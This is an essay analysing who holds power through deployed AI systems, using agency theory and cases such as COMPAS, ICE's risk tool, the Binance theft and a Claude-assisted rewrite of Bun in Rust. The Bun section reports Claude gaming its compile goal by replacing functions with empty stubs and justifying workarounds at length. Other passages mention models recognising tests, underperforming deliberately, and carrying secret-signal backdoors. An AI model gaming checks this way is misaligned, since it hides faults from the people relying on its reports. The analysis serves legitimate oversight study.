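The signals developers watch, such as user ratings, can also mislead them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe risks received a thumbs-up more often than average. A developer who relied on ratings to find problems would miss these cases, or even train the model to produce more of them.

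Whether an off switch is enough to keep power with the developer depends partly on why nobody notices the reason to use it. If the developer skips a routine check that would reveal the problem, it has the power and is failing to use it. OpenAI was in roughly this position in April 2025, since its own testers had given it a hint. If no known check would reveal the problem, the switch by itself lets the developer control whether the system runs, but not what it does while running.

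An off switch may also be too disruptive to use. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues observe that organisations redesign their procedures around an AI system and train their staff to work with it, which makes removing it highly disruptive. A hospital might still shut down a scheduling system that was endangering patients, but it would not do so over a slightly unfair rota. Unless someone can also correct individual schedules, the switch gives the hospital control over disasters and leaves smaller matters to the system. The more disruptive a shutdown would be, the more problems the hospital would tolerate to avoid one.

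### Do chatbots have power over their users?

Lazar says ChatGPT and Claude "seem pretty clear cases" of systems that exercise power over their users. The evidence on the first condition is mixed, as the persuasion experiment shows, but some users give a chatbot a great deal of influence. Sharma and colleagues found people who addressed the AI as "Master" and asked its permission for basic decisions. Others sent messages it had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

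The third condition is the difficult one, because developers train these systems, give them standing instructions and can withdraw them. Lazar relies on this control elsewhere in the same paper, treating a chatbot's refusals as a way for companies such as OpenAI to govern users and attributing significant power to the people who design belief-shaping systems. The paper's conclusion is also more cautious, describing AI systems exercising significant power themselves as "a very real prospect".

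The protests against OpenAI's plan to retire GPT-4o are good evidence that customers had power over the company, but poor evidence that the chatbot did, because the resistance came from users. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said that it would shut the older model down. Users protested, and Fortune (2026) reports that within days the company agreed to keep it for paying customers. OpenAI improved its newer models in response to user feedback, then announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about six months after it had first planned to remove it. By then, only 0.1 per cent of users chose GPT-4o each day (OpenAI, 2026).

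So "pretty clear" is too strong, though the claim is more convincing for particular pieces of advice. When a chatbot tells someone that their partner is toxic and that they should leave, nobody at the company chose that advice, and probably nobody there will see it before the user acts. The developer has general control over how the model talks about relationships, but can't use it in time to change that conversation.

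It is also unclear what would hold this power. Millions of conversations may run on one model, but a chatbot in one of them doesn't normally direct the others. In Lazar's terms, the chatbots look more like an aggregate (a set of individuals with no internal structure) than an organised group. The developer can change all of them at once, which suggests that power over users as a population belongs mainly to the developer, even if each chatbot has some power over the person it is talking to.

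### Shared power

The developer and the system can both have power over the same person. Dahl measures each party's power by how much difference its action makes. Suppose a bank tells its chatbot to promote a savings account, and 30% of customers who ask about money then open one, compared with 10% without the instruction. The bank's power over this choice is 0.30 − 0.10, or 0.20.

With the instruction held fixed, a customer has a 0.35 chance of opening an account if the chatbot stresses the interest rate and a 0.15 chance if it mentions the account in passing. The chatbot's choice therefore also makes a difference of 0.20. The two differences each compare what happened with a different alternative, so they are not shares of a fixed total. The chatbot's difference counts as its own power only if it could really have done otherwise and the bank could not settle which approach it took. If the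 bank could easily specify the approach and check that the chatbot followed it, most of that power would be the bank's as well.

Velez and colleagues divided the work in much this way. They chose which side each chatbot would take and let it decide when to bring up basic income and what to say. The researchers kept some control over the details by having a second model label clumsy attempts, so the platform could remove those in a reply's closing paragraph before the participant saw them.

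A developer can also increase both kinds of power together. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that extra training in persuasion can make a model substantially more persuasive. A company that trains its chatbot this way gains more influence over users, and so does the chatbot whenever the company leaves it to choose the argument. Lazar expects the balance of power to shift towards the systems if people come to rely on vast models that nobody understands. Whether this happens depends on whether developers' ability to understand and correct their models keeps up.

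### Holding power and seeking it

A system can meet all three conditions without wanting power, just as a child can inherit a throne without seeking it. The purchasing agent has power over suppliers because the firm gave it a budget and stopped checking, and it need not have tried to get either. An agent could also seek power without gaining any, for example by repeatedly asking for a larger budget that its manager always refuses.

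Much of the worry about advanced AI is that capable agents will tend to seek power because it helps with almost any goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tests this argument with a mathematical model of agents with random goals and finds some truth in it. But it is often impossible to tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what the agent wants, so the argument may be of little use for predicting what a particular agent will do. It is more useful when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

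Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, is more sceptical, and argues that an agent will not necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments do not show that AI agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. If that is right, there is less reason to fear that the purchasing agent will try to take over the firm, although the supplier it dropped has still lost half its sales.

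## Finding the people who hold power through a deployed system

The supplier that the purchasing agent dropped might ask who could have prevented it. Someone at the firm set the agent's targets, someone let it place orders without approval, and another company probably trained the model. The best argument for the instrument view is that such a search nearly always finds people who could have changed the result. These people still hold the power, even though they may have divided the work so finely that none of them feels responsible.

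### Seven positions

An investigator can ask Dahl's basic question about each party involved in the system: if this party had chosen otherwise, what would have changed for the person affected? The investigator can also ask how soon the change would have come and what the party would have had to risk or give up. A developer who could have helped the supplier only by retraining the model for several months had less power over the supplier than a manager who could have restored its orders by Friday. A clerk who can overrule a system only by risking dismissal has less power than a director who can do it with an email.

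| Position | If this party had chosen otherwise, what would have changed? | How soon, and at what cost to the party? |
|---|---|---|
| Sets the objective | Would the system have favoured a different result for this person? | Often within days, perhaps at the expense of profit |
| Trains the model | Would other data or rewards have led it to treat this person differently? | Usually after weeks or months, and only in copies the developer can update |
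| Owns the weights and computers | Could the owner have withdrawn the model or refused to run it? | At once, if the owner will accept the lost business |
| Deploys the system | Would the person have dealt with another system, or with a human? | Cheaply before launch, with more disruption afterwards |
| Grants its permissions | Would the system have been able to take the step that did the harm? | Often within minutes, for some loss of convenience |
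| Uses it | Would another instruction, or ignoring the answer, have led to a different result? | At once, for some extra work |
| Can overrule it | Would an objection have come in time to count? | Only before the result takes effect, and perhaps at the risk of blame |

The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. The last column gives typical answers, which an investigator would have to check in each case. One company may hold several positions. The answers do not determine who is legally liable.

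### COMPAS and the judges

COMPAS is a program that scores how likely criminal defendants are to reoffend. American courts have used it in bail and sentencing decisions. Lazar argues that the chief executive of Northpointe (now Equivant), the company behind it, can influence bail decisions in many places at once, which no individual could previously do without going through the legislature or the courts. One choice about what counts as fair affects thousands of cases.

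That choice became a public controversy after *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reported that the software was biased against black people. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in court, explains why the company has to choose. When two groups reoffend at different rates, a score cannot normally satisfy every measure of fairness. Suppose that 50 out of 100 people in one group would reoffend, and 20 out of 100 in another. A score flags 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group would reoffend. But it also wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in the first group who would not reoffend, and only 8 of the 80 in the second. If the company equalised those error rates, a high score would no longer indicate the same risk in both groups.

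So a different choice by Northpointe would have changed a lot of scores, probably at modest cost to the company. The effect on defendants would have depended on the judges, and the evidence that scores influence judges is weaker than Lazar's example suggests. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have so far had modest effects on judges at most. They describe the first randomised trial in a court, which tested a different tool called the Public Safety Assessment. Judges who saw its recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but they made about as many mistakes of each kind as judges who did not see them. Agreement alone is poor evidence of power, since many of those judges might have made the same decision anyway. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports that judges in Virginia changed their sentencing when they first received a risk tool and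 later relied on it less.

*Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, a study of COMPAS itself by Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, found a larger effect. It compared over ten thousand court records from before and after Broward County, Florida, began using the program. Judges became much less likely to confine people with low scores than they had been to confine similar people before, and much more likely to confine people with high scores. They confined fewer people overall, but the gap in confinement rates between black and white defendants grew. Other things may have changed in Broward over the same period, but if the scores caused the difference, Northpointe had considerable power over defendants there.

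The people who turn a score into advice may have more power than the people who calculate it. Bail judges in Kentucky already had a risk prediction for each defendant when, in June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation not to set money bail if the predicted risk was low or moderate. The method of calculating the risk stayed the same. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to judges taking less of the blame for a rearrest if they followed a recommendation. The extra leniency came from whoever wrote the policy and from judges willing to follow it, rather than from the makers of the prediction.

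The US immigration enforcement agency, ICE, changed its risk tool's advice in the opposite direction. The tool could once recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor, but in 2017 ICE altered it so that it never recommended release. *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman 2025) found that releases fell from around 10% of decisions to around 5%. In Dahl's terms, whoever ordered the change lowered the average detainee's chance of release by about 0.05, which halved it. Albright points out that ICE changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so the missing recommendation may not explain the whole drop. That matters for understanding officers' psychology, but much less for tracing power, because ICE made both changes.

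Lazar is therefore right that Northpointe's chief executive can affect more cases than any judge, though in each case the judge probably has more power over the defendant.

### Feeds and phones

The owner of a social media platform can change what users see without going through a judge. If the owner had not ordered a change to the feed, millions of people would have seen different posts, probably within days, and the owner could have chosen to accept the consequences. Engineers also have some power because, as Lazar notes, they have to choose something measurable, such as clicks, to stand in for the platform's goals, and a different measure would produce a different feed. But an engineer who refused the owner's order could probably only delay it until a colleague wrote the code. A sale of the company comes close to a direct test of the owner's power, because the owner changes while most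 of the users stay. Lazar takes the change of leadership at Twitter in 2022 as evidence of how easily a platform's goals can change with its owner.

Apple and Google had a less visible kind of power during the COVID-19 pandemic. Health authorities wanted phone apps that could find the contacts a patient had forgotten or never known by name. According to Lazar, such apps could work on iPhones and Android phones only through a Bluetooth protocol that the two companies had developed. The companies chose a decentralised design, which avoided a central database of who had met whom but also prevented the apps from supplementing the work of human contact tracers.

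Nothing about this required AI. Apple and Google had power because an app can use a phone's Bluetooth only as the operating system allows, and they granted the permissions. If they had chosen otherwise, a health ministry could have combined the app's records with its own interviews once phones had received an update. Users would have lost some privacy, and the companies perhaps some of their reputation for protecting it. A health ministry that wanted a different design could have changed much less. It was formally responsible for public health and it deployed the app, but it could only accept the protocol or launch an app that worked badly.

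If only Apple had changed its mind, Android phones would have kept the old design, so the two companies had more power together than either had alone. Lazar objects that they lacked the authority to weigh privacy against public health for everyone, even if they did it correctly. This objection makes sense only if the companies really made the decision.

### Models that the developer cannot recall

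The people who hold power through a model are harder to trace when the company that trained it has released its weights, because anyone can download them, adapt them and run the result on their own computers. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies that use open-weight models from China (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The chairs warn that a company that adopts a model also adopts the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it, and that those people increasingly answer to Beijing.

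Airbnb, one of the companies, runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One version powers an assistant for guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb has no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and has paid none of them.

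Suppose the assistant gives a guest bad advice. If Alibaba had trained Qwen differently, the advice might have been better, unless Airbnb's own changes had removed the difference. But Alibaba cannot recall or alter the copy on Airbnb's servers, so changing its mind today would not affect the guest. The influence that worries the committees may well be present, but it dates from the training, much as the subway's inaccessibility dates from its construction. Airbnb now has effective control, because it can correct the assistant or switch it off.

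Companies that download a model can even undo some of what its developer built into it. The House committee says that people can strip the safeguards from an open model by Zhipu, another Chinese developer, with a few thousand dollars of computing. The committee rightly presents this as a danger, but it is also evidence of how little the developer can control after release.

The committee has better arguments for lasting Chinese power. It warns that the models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. A developer that had trained a model to respond to a secret signal would keep some control over copies it could never recall. Developers can also change the terms for later versions. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. Such restrictions would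 give a developer leverage over a company that wants its next model, but the company could keep using the one it has.

Companies can replace some models much more easily than others. DoorDash, the delivery company, told the committees that it could switch away from most of its Chinese models almost immediately, but that one, embedded in a larger system, might take six months to replace.

### The Binance theft

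On 29 October 2026 thieves took $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes how they did it, based on the company's incident report. In June an engineer downloaded a developer tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but by then the attackers knew what he was responsible for and whom he worked with. In September they approached a second engineer about a job at a fictitious company, and after several interviews they sent him a coding test containing malware. On 20 October they used the second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of the systems of two developers who worked on its wallets. Nine days later they ran a script with stolen credentials against the service that signs transactions, and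 emptied five wallets of the currency XRP within four minutes before moving on to bitcoin and other currencies.

The security executive Ori Segal says in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the new part of the attack was its use of the victim's own AI. He thinks every other step, including the use of an overly broad deployment permission, was conventional and needed no model.

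If the attackers had chosen otherwise, there would have been no theft. If Binance had granted narrower permissions, the stolen credentials might not have been enough, and Binance would probably have given up little more than some convenience. Binance also had the authority to stop the withdrawals, but it had little time to use it because the first wallets emptied in four minutes. The AI tool's importance is less clear, because without it the attackers might have reached the two developers by another route, as they had reached the first two engineers.

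Nothing in these accounts suggests that the tool had aims of its own. As one would expect of an instrument, it served the attackers' purposes, even though they used it on a system Binance had set up for its own. The theft also shows why ownership is a poor guide to who has power, since the attackers were exercising power through the tool on 20 October while Binance still owned it.

### Where tracing fails

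Some effects have so many contributors that no single one makes a noticeable difference. A feed that learns from clicks would show much the same posts if any one user had clicked on something else, so Dahl's M is close to zero for each user, even though it may be large for all of them together. M can also be exactly zero for people who plainly had a say. Suppose three managers vote on whether to install a loan-scoring system, and two votes are enough. If all three vote in favour, the system would still have been installed if any one of them had voted against it.

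For the managers, we can ask what they could have done as a group. If all three had voted against the system, it would not exist. This test works for people who can make decisions together, as the managers can and as Apple and Google did. It doesn't work for the users of a feed, who jointly cause the result but can't choose a different one because they have no procedure for agreeing on what to click.

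Other people could change an outcome but don't know it. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. IANS reports that this became public only after an independent developer identified the base. Until then, a customer with a policy against Chinese models could have stopped using the product at any time but had no reason to think the policy applied. The committee chairs want an "AI bill of materials", which would help buyers find out which models are inside a product. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that this is one of twelve recommendations.

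Courts that use COMPAS have had a similar problem. A Wisconsin defendant named Loomis challenged his sentence because the judge had considered his score. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Loomis could not examine how much each answer had counted, because Northpointe treats this as a trade secret. The state's supreme court let judges keep using the scores if the reports carried certain warnings, which *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) quotes. One warning was that no completed study had yet checked the tool against Wisconsin's population. Wisconsin judges could disregard a score at any time, but they had little basis for deciding when to. Northpointe could have changed the scores, but without such a study it would not have known how accurate they were in Wisconsin either.

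Other officials have only nominal authority, which is the formal right to decide, whether or not they can change the outcome. After ICE removed the release recommendation, its officers could still order a release, but Hausman found that supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they did. The officers' choices then mattered less, and the supervisors and whoever had changed the tool held more of the power. In this case, tracing power only requires looking one level up. Tracing fails if people at every level have only nominal authority, as might happen in an institution whose rules bind even its most senior officials.

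Officials often have more freedom than the rules suggest. An inspector general's report of June 2024, described in HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*, found that ICE had not carried out the risk assessment for 33% of the people it detained, so the tool's advice could not have affected those cases. The Kentucky judges were also free to ignore their recommendations if they were willing to take more of the blame for a mistake. An official who says "I had no choice" may mean that the alternative was impossible or only that it was unpleasant. The question about the consequences of overriding the tool is meant to distinguish the two.

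### Does failure to find a holder show that there is none?

The FBI attributes the Binance theft to a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea denies it, but their dispute gives no reason to doubt that people stole the money. An investigator who interviewed only the tool's owners, administrators and authorised users would have missed the attackers, who had the power but did not openly hold any of the seven positions. Trade secrets and undisclosed base models also make the people who hold power harder to find, but no less likely to exist.

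Suppose an investigator asks about every party, including groups that could realistically act together, and finds that none could have changed the outcome in time without unbearable loss. That would be good evidence that no human has power over the outcome, but it would not show that the system does. If the system only applies written rules, as BOSCO did, then nobody has power over the outcome. A system that could have done otherwise would be a much better candidate for holding that power.

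A person has power over what a deployed system does now only if they can change or stop the system before the effect occurs. Defenders of the instrument view may reply that somebody could have decided not to build or deploy it. This is nearly always true, but it doesn't show that anyone has power over the system now. Parents could have decided not to have a child, and this does not give them power over what the child does at forty.

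Several parties in these cases pass that stricter test. ICE could restore the release recommendation, Airbnb can alter its assistant, and Apple and Google could have changed their protocol while people were still using the apps. This substantially supports the instrument view. But all these decisions concern rules and settings, which affect many people at once. As with other chatbots, nobody at Airbnb chose the particular advice the guest received.

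## How delegated discretion can become independent power

Airbnb left the wording of that advice to its assistant, much as the firm in the earlier example left the choice of suppliers to its purchasing agent. Economists and political scientists have a theory of this kind of delegation. They call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. An agent in this sense can be a lawyer, a government department or a purchasing program, and it need not have a mind or free will.

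Michael Jensen and William Meckling described this problem in economic terms in *Theory of the Firm* (1976). A manager who owns a whole company pays the full cost of every office luxury. Once the manager has sold 80% of the shares, a dollar's worth of luxury costs the manager 20 cents and the other shareholders 80. The temptations they list include buying a bigger computer than the company needs and buying supplies from friends. The shareholders can pay for audits, but sensible ones stop when the next audit would cost more than it saves. Jensen and Meckling call the shareholders' remaining loss the residual loss. Principals therefore put up with some unwanted conduct even when nobody has been careless.

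In politics, disagreement among those in charge often prevents them from correcting a delegate. In *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast considered a US government agency that drifts away from the deal behind the law it administers. Leaving vetoes and overrides aside, only a new law can bring the agency back, and the House, the Senate and the president must all agree to it. Any one of them that prefers the agency's new policy to the old one can block the correction. The agency can therefore keep its new policy without persuading anyone, as long as that policy divides the people above it.

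*Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (2006), edited by Darren Hawkins, David Lake, Daniel Nielson and Michael Tierney, distinguishes discretion from slack. A principal grants discretion by stating a goal and letting the agent choose how to reach it. Agency slack is conduct that departs from what the principal wants and goes uncorrected. The agent may do too little work or shift the result towards something it prefers. If the firm tells its purchasing agent to find packaging below a certain price, the choice of supplier is within the agent's discretion. If the agent stops comparing quotes, or comes to favour suppliers whose websites it can read easily, that is slack, which the firm did not grant.

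### Who gets the discretion

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik et al., 2023) applies this theory to AI, with humans as the principals. One of the four features it associates with greater agency is underspecification, the degree to which a system can reach a goal without being told how. For example, someone who compiles a literature review with a search engine chooses the queries and decides which papers matter. If a system produces the review from the topic alone, it makes those choices, and the user may be unable to make them even if they want to.

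Instructions can leave a choice open even when they seem complete. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives the example of two diners, Nate and Kate, who agree that an exciting restaurant is more than twice as good as a dull one. They also agree that they have an even chance of getting into the exciting one, which takes no reservations, and are certain of a table at the dull one. If dinner at the exciting restaurant is worth 10, dinner at the dull one 4 and no dinner 0, trying the exciting one is worth 5 on average. Nate takes that chance, but Kate prefers the certain 4. An AI assistant that knew these values and probabilities would still need to know how much risk its user would accept.

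Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to set an AI assistant's attitude to risk. A proxy agent copies its user's attitude, which leaves the choice with the user, while the developer of an off-the-shelf tool fixes or tightly limits the tool's attitude. If neither the user nor the developer has thought about risk, the assistant will still book something, and its choice will depend on whatever tendency its training happened to leave.

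Public administration went through an earlier version of this change. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis studied Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. Officials had once decided individual cases, but as computers took over routine decisions, much of their discretion passed to the people who designed the systems and turned the law into code. BOSCO fits this pattern. But when a system learns how to handle cases, its designers might choose only the target and the training data, and some of their discretion may then pass to the system.

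### A model with numbers

The theory can show how much room an agent has to act. Suppose the possible outcomes lie on a line. The principal wants 0 and loses one unit for every step away from it, while the agent tends towards 10. The principal can overrule the agent and restore 0, but loses 3 units by doing so.

The principal would overrule a choice of 5, because losing 3 by overruling the agent is better than losing 5, but it would let a choice of 2 stand. The agent can therefore choose 3 without being overruled, assuming that a principal with nothing to gain either way does nothing. If overruling the agent means a loss of 12, the principal won't correct even an outcome of 10, so the agent settles at 10. In general, the outcome is the smaller of *a*, the outcome the agent tends towards, and *c*, the principal's loss from overruling the agent.

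| Agent tends towards | Cost of overruling | Furthest outcome the principal would tolerate | Actual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

If the principal had told the agent that anything up to 1 was fine, the first unit would be discretion. With an overruling cost of 3, the next two would be slack.

An agent that tends towards 0 has as much room as one that tends towards 10, but it doesn't use that room, so it has power without exercising it. With an overruling cost of 12, a principal who always gets the outcome it wants is relying on the agent's tendencies, even if it believes it is in charge. Those tendencies can change without the principal doing anything. If the developer of the purchasing agent releases an update that tends towards 10, the firm will discover how much room it had given the agent.

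Part of that leeway may belong to the developer, who can change at will what the agent tends to do. The leeway is the agent's own power only if the agent could use it. A fixed program that can return only 0 has no such power, even if it also costs 12 to replace.

An agent can fit the model without working out what its principal will tolerate. Suppose a developer trains a system by correcting only the departures that human raters think are worth the trouble, and the raters ignore any departure of up to 3. Training will remove the large departures and may leave the small ones. The resulting behavior looks like that of an agent that knew the limit, even though the system may contain no representation of it.

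### What makes overruling expensive

AI can make its decisions harder to overrule in several ways, one of which is acting before anyone can correct it. If an agent proposes replacing a supplier and a manager has a week to consider it, the manager can simply say no. If the agent has already signed with another supplier, the manager must break a contract to reverse the decision, which is much harder.

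Suppose the purchasing agent handles 1,000 orders, and each departs from what the firm wants by enough to lose it 2 units. Reviewing and correcting an order costs 3, so the manager corrects none and the firm loses 2,000. If a new rule could fix the problem and cost 100 to write and test, it would pay for itself after 50 orders. But the manager would first have to notice that the orders all depart from what the firm wants in the same direction, and someone who looks at orders one at a time has no reason to notice this.

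Opacity prevents a manager from telling whether a delegate has departed slightly or greatly from the manager's wishes. If checking is difficult and most departures are small, the manager will sensibly let them all stand, including the large ones. A lack of expertise has a similar effect even when the manager can see everything. Max Weber compared a political master facing a trained official to a dilettante facing an expert. A minister can ask another expert, but a firm that can only afford a second opinion from the same AI model gains less from asking than it may think.

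Small departures can add up along a chain of delegation. Suppose a firm's agent settles 3 units away from what the firm asked for and hires a second agent, which takes 3 as its target and settles at 6. A third takes 6 as its target and settles at 9. Each agent has departed by only 3 from what it was asked to do. The firm would gladly pay 3 to correct a departure of 9, but it may see only the first agent's report. Long chains are not always worse than short ones, because departures in opposite directions would cancel out. But agents built on the same model probably tend to depart in the same direction.

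### 535,000 lines in eleven days

Bun is a popular set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. Its creator, Sumner, wrote it in the programming language Zig and wanted to move it to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had made Bun crash. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to make the move. Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025.

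In 11 days, one engineer supervised Claude's conversion of a program with about 535,000 lines. To read the original in that time, a person working ten hours a day would have to read 81 lines a minute. The new version added over a million lines, so reading all of Claude's work would have required nearly twice that speed. From these numbers alone, one might expect Claude to have had enormous discretion.

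But Sumner didn't need to read every line. Bun already had a test suite written in a third language, so the same tests could run on the old program and the new one. On one platform they made almost 1.4 million checks. Claude had to get all the tests to pass on six platforms, and nobody deleted or skipped any to make that easier. Before merging the new code, Sumner confirmed that the tests were really running.

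The project had a lot of other supervision too. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, had it write up the result as a guide, and tried the method on three files before applying it to 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each copy that wrote code, at least two others looked for faults. The reviewers saw only the proposed change, not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong. Sumner checked that the reviewers were catching real discrepancies, and also read a lot of the code. The developer Willison (2026) calls the result "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering", which is a reason not to treat it as typical of how firms delegate.

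Claude still departed from its instructions. When told to make every part of the program compile, it replaced functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins. It also wrote long comments justifying its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it, and the problem stopped within a few hours. In the model's terms, overruling Claude was easy because one change to the instructions corrected every copy.

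A test suite can limit an agent's discretion only where someone has written a test, and these tests missed some things. By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions, things that had worked in the old version but failed in the new one. One came from a placeholder Claude left in the code, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects hit the limit. Sumner's team fixed all 19, and the new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one.

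The speed of the port is weak evidence of who had power over Bun. Sumner could have discarded the port on the eleventh day and kept the old program, at a cost of about $165,000 in computing at list prices. The tests mattered more than reading the code, and people had decided most of what counted as success before Claude began. An agent that writes both the program and its tests has much more discretion, because it also influences which mistakes anyone will see. No comparable test suite exists for checking whether a purchasing agent treats its suppliers fairly.

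### The 88% figure

Bun is one project, and companies publish few figures on how often people still intervene in AI's work. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated AI research and development from end to end. It says some parts are becoming automated but humans remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute.

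Who decides what the code should do is a better guide to control than the share of it that AI writes. A manager who dictates letters, for example, decides what they say without writing them. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI's share of new code at Google rose from 25% in October 2024 to 75%, with human developers reviewing the results.

However, the 88% figure measures only how many changes needed a person, not how much the person decided. Telling a model to try again counts as steering it, and so does specifying the whole design. The other 12% might be corrected spelling mistakes or might include important code. A model that needs help is also not necessarily under human control. It may need a person whenever it gets stuck, yet do something unwanted at other times, when nobody is watching. Conversely, a company could in principle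 let AI make every change unaided and still keep control through good tests and the ability to undo changes.

*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, has since called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The article describes this as AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors. The remark is hard to reconcile with the October finding on acceleration, unless the situation changed within weeks or Kavukcuoglu meant something broader. It is reasonably consistent with the 88% figure, because AI can contribute a great deal to work that people direct. The balance of power depends on whether the people at Google DeepMind could still recognise and reverse a bad change before it affected the next model.

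### Is slack only poor workmanship?

Defenders of the instrument view can argue that when an AI system departs from its instructions, it has a defect, not power of its own, and its owner needs a better product. Similarly, a roofer whose tiles leak has done a bad job but has not gained power over the householder.

Most of Bun's regressions fit that description. For example, Zig and Rust have similar-looking commands for checking a condition while a program runs. The Zig command runs in every version of the program, but the Rust one is removed from the version that goes to users, and in one place a necessary step was removed with it. Claude had nothing to gain from this mistake, which served no goal that Sumner had given it.

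The empty functions are harder to dismiss because they served a goal, getting the program to compile, which Claude took too literally. If other functions had failed to compile, Claude would presumably have emptied those instead. The thermostat didn't adapt in this way.

Chan and colleagues also distinguish agency from mistakes and bugs, and reject the view that developers fully control how their systems behave. They point out that a system trained to predict what users want may instead change users' interests. This might look like success to the developer, because the predictions come true. But they insist that calling such a system an agent does not make its developers any less responsible.

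Slack of this kind still falls short of power. Sumner corrected the empty functions before they could affect anyone outside the project. Even an uncorrected error would have to pass Lazar's test to become the system's own power.

Suppose the purchasing agent misreads one invoice and drops a supplier. That could ruin the supplier, but the agent did not choose between suppliers in any useful sense. If a manager could have caught the mistake in time, the manager had the power to prevent it. If nobody could have, the outcome was bad luck that nobody had power over.

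Now suppose the agent moves its orders to suppliers that reply within a minute, because this helps it finish its tasks. The firm forbids it to rank suppliers by speed. The agent then starts to prefer suppliers with automated order forms, which are mostly the same ones, so the departure continues in a different form despite the correction. If the firm can't detect this before small suppliers lose their business, the agent has power over them, even though it isn't trying to affect them and every order looks reasonable.

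How long the error lasts also matters. A supplier might survive a week without orders but fail after three months. The same slack could therefore be a nuisance at a firm that reviews its suppliers weekly and a form of power at one that reviews them once a year. The difference is one of degree, and the workmanship objection is right about the many harmless cases.

### Screening, incentives, monitoring and rivals

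Principals have standard ways to limit slack in human agents. In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt uses the law and economics of agency to examine how well these carry over to AI. Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work reliably on systems that make decisions people cannot interpret and act at unprecedented speed and scale. I think these remedies differ more in how well they carry over than Kolt's assessment suggests.

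Screening is in some ways easier with software than with people. A firm can run an AI agent on a thousand old purchase orders and compare the results, which it couldn't ask of a job candidate. It can then deploy copies of exactly the system it tested. But a capable model may recognise a test and behave differently in it, and Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon covers both evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. An update to the model can also make the test results out of date.

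Incentives that restrain human agents carry over badly to AI agents. A human buyer who could gain $500 from a supplier's bribe has reason to refuse it if the chance of being caught is one in ten and the penalty is more than $5,000. An AI agent has no salary to lose. A developer can penalise it during training, but this changes what the system tends to do rather than giving it a reason to hold back. In the model, training moves *a* towards 0 and leaves *c* unchanged. If the training succeeds, the firm gets the outcome it wants, but the agent has as much room to act as before. If the training rewards the wrong thing, as OpenAI's did when it gave weight to users' ratings, it can create the slack it was supposed to remove.

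Monitoring does reduce the room for discretion. Software can record every step it takes, which no human buyer would do or tolerate. But someone has to read the records, and a firm that delegates to save staff time will not want to spend that time on checking, particularly if its competitors don't. It can check a small random sample instead, which is a good way to find common problems. If one order in ten has a certain fault, a random sample of 50 orders has about a 0.5% chance of missing it. If the fault affects one order in 10,000, a sample of that size will almost certainly miss it.

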